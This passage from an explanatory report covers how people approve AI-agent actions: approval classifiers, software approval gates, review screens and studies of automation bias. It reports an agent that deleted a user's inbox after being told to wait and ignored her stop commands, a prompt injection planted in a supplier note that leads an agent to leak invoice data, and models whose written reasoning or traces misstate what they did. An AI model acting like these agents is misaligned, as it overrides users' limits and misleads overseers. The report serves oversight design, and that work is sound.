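People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that told participants the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone without such feedback (*g* = −0.31), and possibly better with it (*g* = 0.3, though the uncertainty includes zero).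 None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. An employee who approves payments rarely gets this feedback, because most bad approvals never come to light. Her employer could provide it by deliberately placing known mistakes among the requests she reviews.

### Whether an automatic check keeps people in control

When a classifier approves a command, the command runs without a person deciding that it should. The user therefore lacks decisive control over the command's effects, however accurate the classifier is. Defenders of automatic approval can accept this and reply that people give up very little control, because a person who approves nearly everything has only nominal control over the outcome.

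Many users had already stopped approving each action themselves. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all approvals switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session that way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A classifier that stops most dangerous commands is clearly better than no check at all.

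Automatic approval can also leave the important decisions with a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Claude Code's users can write rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask for approval first, and these rules still apply in auto mode. On this view, people control the agent by setting its limits, and the classifier applies them.

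That defence depends on people setting the limits. Most of Yan's participants put off the decision. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules for shell commands, but many of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Yang and colleagues found that when the user hasn't stated a limit for the remaining requests, the check has to infer one, and often does so in the agent's favour. A new default makes this worse, because someone who has never thought about approvals is unlikely to have written any rules.

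Users may also be unable to tell who is deciding. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they often forced users to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not make it ask every time. Michael and Roesner conclude that such products appear to give users control while actually reducing it.

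Relying on one check for everyone creates a further risk. Different people make different mistakes, so a fraudulent invoice that fools one company's employee may not fool another's. If thousands of companies use the same classifier, an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can use that wording against all of them. The supplier can also change the classifier overnight, and a company that relied on last month's error rate might not notice.

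Both sides have a point, because some automatic checks can only block an action, while others can approve it. The person stays in control if a check can only block, since nothing happens without their approval, but a check that can approve takes the decision away from them. Letting a check approve is reasonable for frequent actions that somebody can undo, but not for those that an organisation has decided a person must approve. If the person is poor at catching errors, the organisation should improve what they see or give them fewer requests, and if neither works, it should move the action to "never".

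For the invoice agent, standing rules could allow filing and forbid changes to bank details. A program could compare each payment's account number with the one on file and block any mismatch, so that the employee is asked to approve only the remaining payments. A second model could read outgoing emails and block any that promise a supplier something. The company shouldn't send her the blocked emails with an approve button, because Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excess actions a model had flagged. If she wants to promise early payment, she can write the email herself.

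## Making sure nothing happens without the approval

Once the company has decided which of the invoice agent's actions the employee must approve, its software must block those actions until she approves them. Telling the agent to "confirm before acting" doesn't block them, because the model can misread, ignore or lose that instruction among the other text it reads, and then act without her approval.

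### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent deleted hundreds of messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, and finally ran to the computer it was on and shut it down there. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

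Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software compresses older text when a session gets too long. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the compression. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation, because she had tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction and thought she might have missed one. In either case, once the model chose to delete a message, the software deleted it without any further check.

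The agent later apologised and wrote her rule into a memory file, which survives compression. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still only an instruction. If Yue had given her agent access that let it read email but not delete it, any attempt to delete email after losing the instruction would have failed.

OpenClaw has an approval step that software enforces. However, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shows that this step covers only commands the agent runs on the host computer, and that asking the user for approval is off by default. Users therefore have to turn it on and check that the actions they care about go through the approval step.

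### How the approval step works

**The agent should only be able to propose an action.** *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model never receives credentials for a database or payment system. In the office, the agent would have no password for the mail server or the bank. It would submit the exact email it proposes to a separate control program, which holds the password.

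**The control program saves the request and waits.** Toolkits for building agents provide much of this. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that, in its toolkit, a run that reaches a protected tool stops without executing it and returns a list of pending approvals. The application collects the answers and resumes the same run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* adds that the application can save the paused run in a database, so the employee can answer the next morning even if the server has restarted. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the run instead ends with a request showing the tool's name and details, and the answer starts a new run.

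Saving a run creates practical problems. The saved data can include whatever the application gave the agent, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of that data. If developers expect to update the agent while requests are waiting, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each request and keeping the old version available. When a paused tool resumes in Google's Genkit toolkit, it runs again from the beginning, according to Genkit's *Agent interrupts*. Anything the tool did before the pause could therefore happen twice.

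The toolkit pauses the run, but the company's own code has to send the approval request to a person. One code sample in OpenAI's guide automatically approves every pending request. A Microsoft sample sets the answer to "true" and includes a comment instructing developers to replace it with real input. If a company copied either sample unchanged, requests would be approved without anyone reviewing them.

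**The reviewer approves, edits or refuses.** LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, adds a fourth option, "respond", for answering the agent's questions. It warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model would treat the message as a successful result. The invoice agent might then act as if it had sent an email that never went out. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, since a large change can lead the model to change its approach and run the tool again.

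**The approval applies to the exact details.** The system can execute something different from what the reviewer saw, so the approval has to be tied to the action itself. The control program can do this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. For an email, the fingerprint should cover the recipient, subject, text and attachments. The program must first put these details into a standard form, or the same email could produce two different fingerprints. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a published standard that fixes details such as the order of the fields and the format of numbers.

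*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes storing each approval as a record of the action, the person's confirmation, the number of permitted uses, the start and expiry times, and the context, such as the task and the version of the rules. Changing the action, the context, the number of uses or the lifetime makes the record invalid.

**Each approval works once.** The control program in *Agenra* (2026) records which approvals have been issued and which have been used. It allows a protected action only if the action matches an approval that the reviewer has issued and the agent hasn't yet used. If the tool fails, the approval still counts as used. This is inconvenient but sensible, because a mail server may have sent the message just before the connection broke. An automatic retry could then send a second copy or, with a payment, send the money twice.

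**The program checks again before it acts.** It confirms that the details match what was approved, that the approval is unused and has not expired, and that the rules still permit the action. *Insuring Every Action* also ties the approval to a fingerprint of the data behind the decision, so the approval stops working if that data changes. For example, if someone approves payment for an order at 10:10 and a colleague cancels the order at 10:15, the program can no longer use that approval to pay.

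This last check should be able to block an action but never overrule a refusal. LangChain's toolkit lets developers write a test that decides which actions need a person's review, and it repeats the test when the run resumes. If the test no longer requires review, the tool runs even if the reviewer refused. Suppose a company requires approval only outside office hours, which start at nine. If the reviewer refuses an email at 8:58 and the run resumes at 9:01, the email goes out. LangChain therefore tells developers that the test must always give the same result for the same action.

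**The program records what happened.** The log should include the proposal, the person's answer, the action that ran and its result. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, reviewers sign their decisions with a private key that only they hold. Each log entry contains a code computed partly from the previous entry's code, so if someone alters an old entry without the log's secret key, the codes no longer match.

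The table shows the states a request can be in.

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted the exact details. | A rule blocks the action, lets it run, or sends it to a person. |
| Waiting | The program has saved the request, and nobody has answered. | The reviewer approves, edits or refuses, or the request expires. An edit creates a new version that needs its own approval. |
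| Approved | One unused approval exists for these details. | The action starts if the final check passes. Otherwise the approval becomes void. |
| Executing | The program has marked the approval as spent and started the action. | The action succeeds, or the result is uncertain. |
| Uncertain | The program doesn't know whether the action took effect. | A person finds out. Trying again requires a new proposal. |
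| Closed | The action succeeded, or the request was blocked, refused, expired or void. | Nothing. A late approval has no effect. |

### Silence, rules and second approvals

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action shouldn't happen. OpenAI recommends that sensitive cybersecurity actions "fail closed" if a review times out, and OpenClaw denies requests that time out by default, although users can change this. Treating silence as consent would put the employee on the loop instead of in it. Some legitimate payments will be late if silence counts as refusal, but for the invoice agent that is usually the less harmful mistake.

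The order in which the program applies its rules can change the result. Anthropic's Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first rule that matches. Docker's agent toolkit checks "allow" before "ask", according to Docker's *Permissions*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that uses the same order and sends a person whatever the "deny" and "allow" rules don't cover.

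Suppose the company allows all email but also has a rule to ask about email to suppliers. Under Claude Code's order, the employee would have to approve the supplier emails, while under Docker's they would go out without approval. If the company instead wants to ask about all email except messages to its own staff, Docker's order can handle that exception, but Claude Code's would require approval for the staff messages too. Checking "ask" first leads to more requests, but it is safer for anything that is hard to undo, because a broad permission can't silently override a rule that requires approval.

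Standing approvals can remove the protection gained by tying an approval to exact details. In OpenAI's toolkit, a reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of a run. For a tool that sends email, that approval would cover every later message, whatever its recipient or content. OpenClaw's standing approvals for scheduled jobs are much narrower. Each covers one exact command in one job, and it stops working if the command differs by a single byte or somebody substantially changes the job.

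For large payments, the company could require two people to approve. The control program would wait until two different accounts had approved the same fingerprint, neither belonging to the person who requested the payment. One stolen password would not be enough to release the money. If the first reviewer edited the amount, both would have to approve the new version. If each reviewer independently caught half of the bad payments, only a quarter would get through. The real improvement is probably smaller, since the second reviewer may look less closely after seeing the first approval.

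### Requests from sub-agents

An agent may give part of its work to another agent. If the invoice agent has a sub-agent that writes to suppliers, the sub-agent's emails need the same approval as the invoice agent's. In OpenAI's toolkit, a sub-agent's approval request goes to the original run, where the person answers it. Approving the start of a sub-agent doesn't approve what it does afterwards, because its tools can require separate approval. Docker's sub-agents inherit the safety setting of the session that started them.

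Automatic checks don't always cover sub-agents. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore recommends placing checks next to the tool that carries out the action. For the invoice agent, the checks would go in the program that sends the email, so that they run no matter which agent wrote it.

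### Limiting what the agent can reach

Slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can access and when it must ask for approval. Rules about when to ask often depend on recognising an action, which can take many forms. In Claude Code, for example, a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match the same upload written as "git -C . push". Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that shouldn't depend on the wording of a command.

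A sandbox is a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and any programs they start. But it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so permission rules are still necessary.

Huang and Zhou recommend nesting limits, starting with the sandbox, then restrictions on files and network access, then caps on spending and the number of requests. The company could give its agent a mail account that can't delete messages and can send at most 20 emails an hour. A similar cap on deletions would have given Yue time to reach her computer. Every limit also makes the agent less useful, and the company would have to raise the email cap in a week when it wrote to all its suppliers.

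### An invoice email from start to finish

Suppose the company lets the agent send fixed acknowledgements by itself but requires approval for any email that disputes an invoice.

At 10:00, the agent finds that Hartley Supplies has billed for twelve chairs when the company ordered ten. It proposes an email to Hartley's accounts office with the invoice attached. The control program finds that no rule forbids the email but that one requires approval for it. It saves the request, computes the fingerprint, and sets the request to expire at noon.

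At 10:20, the employee changes "you have overcharged us" to "please check the quantity" and approves the email. The program computes a new fingerprint from her version and stores an approval that can be used only once.

Before the program sends the email, an automatic reply to an earlier message gives customers a new address at Hartley. The agent resubmits the email with the new recipient under the same approval. The text and attachment are unchanged, but the new recipient changes the fingerprint, so it no longer matches the approved one and the program blocks the email.

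The program could instead have ignored the change and sent the version she approved. OpenClaw has used both methods for commands. In June 2026, it rejected a command that had changed since the request, but now it discards the change and runs the stored command. Both methods respect the reviewer's decision, but refusing is better for this email because the old address may no longer work and somebody should check the new one.

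The program voids the approval, and the agent makes a new proposal. The employee rings Hartley to confirm the address and approves the email at 10:40. The program checks that the details match, that the rules still permit the email and that the invoice is still open. It marks the approval as used and sends the email. If the mail server doesn't confirm delivery, the program records the result as uncertain and doesn't try again. The employee can look in the sent folder and, if the email isn't there, ask the agent to propose it again. If she had gone home at 10:30, the second request would have expired and Hartley would have received nothing.

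### What the design guarantees and assumes

If the design works as intended, the control program sends a disputed-invoice email only after someone using the employee's account has approved its exact details, and at most once for each approval. *Agenra* includes a theorem that each approval permits at most one attempt, even if that attempt fails. Nothing guarantees delivery, so an approved email may never arrive.

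These guarantees apply only to actions that pass through the control program. If the agent also has a browser logged in to the company's webmail, it can send the same email without approval. The company therefore has to find and close every other route, including those opened by old passwords in files the agent can read.

The agent must also be unable to change the program's rules or answer its own approval requests. This is harder to ensure if the agent can operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. OpenClaw's Mac app blocks its own computer-control input while an approval is pending, but this doesn't stop browser automation or other companies' software on the same machine. OpenClaw advises against combining approvals with unrestricted computer use if the user doesn't trust the model.

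The fingerprint has to cover everything the approved action depends on. If the email links to a shared document, somebody can edit the document after the employee approves the email. OpenClaw has a similar problem with commands that run a script, since the script can change while the command stays the same. OpenClaw tries to include the script file in the approval, and doesn't offer approval if it can't identify exactly one file.

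Even if all these assumptions hold, the control program can't tell whether the employee read the email before she approved it.

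## Showing the reviewer what the output says and what it will do

An ordinary approval prompt describes only the next step, so the accounts employee may read every word and still not know what she is approving. She needs to know what the action will do, what it is based on and what is uncertain. She also needs to know what someone originally asked for and the combined effect of this action and the agent's earlier steps.

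The clinic's nurse needs the same things, including whatever the clinic told the patient last week.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

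To find out what a reviewer should see in such cases, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens:

- **Short description:** a conventional prompt that briefly describes the action.
- **Exact details:** the same prompt with the tool call's exact details.
- **Full log:** the exact details, the user's original restriction, and every earlier event in order of time.
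- **Consequence screen:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around the result. It quotes the restriction, and just above the buttons it states the combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind this statement, but has to judge for herself whether the action breaks the rule.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960.

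| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were better organised. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the reduction from better organisation was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Better organisation may therefore have had no effect on unsafe approvals, though it seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

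The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases and that a small diagram of how the file came about might work better.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in most real work. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as the volunteers did, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions. It would also block about 58 more good ones and add almost five hours of reading. That is worthwhile for large payments but probably not for filing. The real benefit could be smaller, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.

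The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequences, but in practice software has to work these out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the tool calls an agent actually makes and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as derived from everything the agent read to produce it. It then compares the proposed action with the user's rule and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

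In a test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 actions that broke a rule, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% without its record of which files came from which other files, and 64% when parts of the log were missing. The office's control program could therefore write reliable consequence statements only if it also logged which files the agent read and wrote.

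The monitor can also block actions by itself. When it blocked both violations and unknowns in a test with one small language model, the agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. No screen reduced unsafe approvals by nearly as much, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. The company should let software block the violations it can recognise and send unknown cases to the employee, with a note of what evidence is missing.

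### When a clearer screen increases false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that browses the web. The agent displays screenshots and a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and reasons. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

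The researchers first watched people use the agent's existing trace, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

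The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are rough because each summary came with different tasks, so the participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the misreading.

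For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new screen with the original. Each participant judged four answers on each screen, half of them wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct (77%) on the new screen and 35 (73%) on the old one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. With so few people, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero.

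The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the statements came from an accurate record, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the full log. The studies differ in many other ways, but a clear layout plausibly makes people surer of whatever it presents. A tick should therefore mean that software has compared the output with an independent record.

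Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two of the original 12 participants noticed this. An agent can't ask about every small choice, but it can list the ones that would change the answer.

### Why a model's account of its reasoning is weak evidence

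Many systems also show the reviewer the model's explanation for its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model asked to explain an answer runs a new computation, starting from the answer it has already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer, so the explanation may be only a plausible story.

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this text is often unfaithful too, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what determined the answer. In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

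Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on remembered patterns, such as the result of adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Models also correct their mistakes without saying so. One can write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later and reach the right answer. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result.

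All these models are now old, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can overstate the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explain their decisions more faithfully, but that certain prompts made explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful. That is a serious problem because a reviewer can't tell whether a convincing explanation is faithful.

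A model's reasoning can still reveal a mistake. If it contains "the patient takes no blood thinners" and the nurse knows the patient takes them, the nurse has found an error. But reasoning that looks fine is weak evidence that the answer is right. If the model writes "I checked the medication list", the nurse should rely on the system's log to tell whether it opened the list. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent papers on medical AI treated chain-of-thought as a real account of how the model decides, so some clinical products may well make the same mistake.

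### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer can still be useful by giving the reviewer something to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or a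 correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

On this account, a link to the right line of the medication list helps the nurse because she can check it in seconds. A paragraph explaining why a dose is appropriate may take her as long to verify as working out the dose herself, so she is likely to skip it or believe it without checking.

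An experiment with doctors gives more mixed evidence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

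Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time if they saw the list and 30% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors, while the list may have discouraged them from considering anything that wasn't on it.

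However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It got 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the top item on its list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranked lists than for step-by-step explanations. Even the result for lists is uncertain, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats.

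### Linked sources, marked changes and claim-by-claim checks

Linking each statement in a text to its source makes the text easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong. People agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8%, while adding links to sources lowered it to 68.2%. With both, it was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

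Links help less than they could because people rarely open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. In Ouyang and Narechania's (2026) *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students checked answers from nine chatbots, and the rates of clicking on references, or even hovering over them, stayed below 25% for every chatbot. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were mostly accurate, but a link to the wrong page could make a false statement look more credible.

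A better method is to show the reviewer the relevant source passage on the screen. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers, 30% of them wrong, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles. Each person saw either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another model's explanation. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

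| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% |

The groups made very different errors, though their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who read the explanation accepted nearly all the correct answers but also most of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. But short passages may leave out something the reviewer needs to judge a summary or a long list.

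Software can also split a text into claims and compare each one with a record or guideline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a test in which experts reviewed 100 claims that such a checker had accepted. Five were wrong in small ways that a tired nurse could easily miss too, such as giving a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Of the accepted claims that a second model had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of accepted claims chosen at random. That comparison rests on only five errors, but it supports highlighting claims on which two checks disagree.

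Checking each claim in a draft can't reveal omissions. These may be especially hard for a reviewer to find, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes. Software can help by looking in the draft for a response to each question and symptom in the patient's message. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags content missing from medical summaries, but its preliminary study involved only three clinicians, so it is too early to say how well such flags work.

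Marking changes helps when a reviewer asks the model to revise a draft. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing its draft directly, but introduced errors. If the screen marks every word the model has added or deleted, the reviewer can see whether the model also changed the dose when asked for a friendlier opening. The marks don't help with mistakes already in the first draft, so the reviewer still has to read that version in full.

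### A review screen for the clinic

Suppose a patient writes to the clinic: "I forgot my warfarin last night. Should I take two tablets tonight? My dentist has also put me on metronidazole." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and metronidazole is an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect and cause bleeding. The model drafts three friendly paragraphs telling her not to double the dose and to take her usual amount tonight. The draft reads well, but it doesn't mention the antibiotic. It also doesn't account for the clinic's message on Monday lowering her dose, so she may not know which amount is "usual".

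The nurse can't discover either problem from the draft alone. The screen should therefore show her the following, in this order:

| Part of the screen | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| The patient's message, in full | The sentence about metronidazole, highlighted and labelled "not answered in the draft" |
| The exact reply and its recipient | The words "your usual dose", highlighted because they are a dose instruction |
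| The evidence for each highlighted claim | The line from the medication list, with the date of its last update |
| What is unknown | "No blood-clotting result since March" |
| The combined effect, just above the "Send" button | "Tells the patient to take her usual dose tonight. On Monday the clinic lowered that dose from 3 mg to 2 mg." |

The clinic should limit highlighting to doses, changes to medicines, advice about when to seek urgent help, unanswered questions, and claims on which the checks disagree. If half of the draft is yellow, the colour no longer helps the nurse decide where to look. Even limited highlighting carries a risk. Participants in workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports, worried that highlighting would give false reassurance and lead people to skim important fields. The nurse should know which kinds of error the highlights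 cover, and that the rest of the draft may also be wrong.

When a check fails, *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, shows the report's claim beside the fact in the record, for example a claim that blood sugar is rising beside a record that shows it is stable. When every check passes, the screen's panel stays closed under a heading such as "Verified". The clinic should copy the side-by-side comparison but not the heading, since a nurse could take "Verified" to mean that she needn't read the draft. A heading such as "Dose matches medication list of 3 May" would show her what the software had compared.

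The main screen should leave out the model's explanation of its own answer, because it takes time to read and could make a wrong draft more persuasive. The full log should be one click away for the rare cases that need it. The main screen should also leave out confidence scores. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should I Trust This?* that some people read a confidence percentage as the chance that an answer is right, and others as the share of the answer that is accurate.

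The draft could also be shorter. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, AI-drafted replies are generally longer than clinicians' own, and clinicians nearly always have to edit them. Three sentences about the dose and the antibiotic would serve this patient better than three paragraphs and give the nurse less to check.

The screen probably won't save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts beside the text. They easily found the information they needed, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to check everything. In Irons and colleagues' study, checking one answer against short passages took 33 seconds. At that rate, checking a draft with four important claims takes a little over two minutes, roughly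 what the clinic allows for a full check. If managers cut that time to one minute because the new screen looks easier to use, the nurse will have time to check only about half the claims.

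## Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent and alert

Even with a good screen, the clinic's nurse may approve a wrong draft. She may be tired, or she may read the draft before thinking about the patient and then see nothing wrong with it. Qualified people are also prone to automation bias.

### How often qualified people miss errors

In the study closest to the clinic's work, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 fictitious patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

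In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which were wrong. On average, they missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that someone checked the content. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many errors they would have made by themselves.

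Physicians trained in AI also make these mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an old model. One group got error-free recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

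The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger, because these averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points means a loss of about 23 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the advice.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also lacked a group that received no advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice improving one group's answers rather than bad advice worsening the other's.

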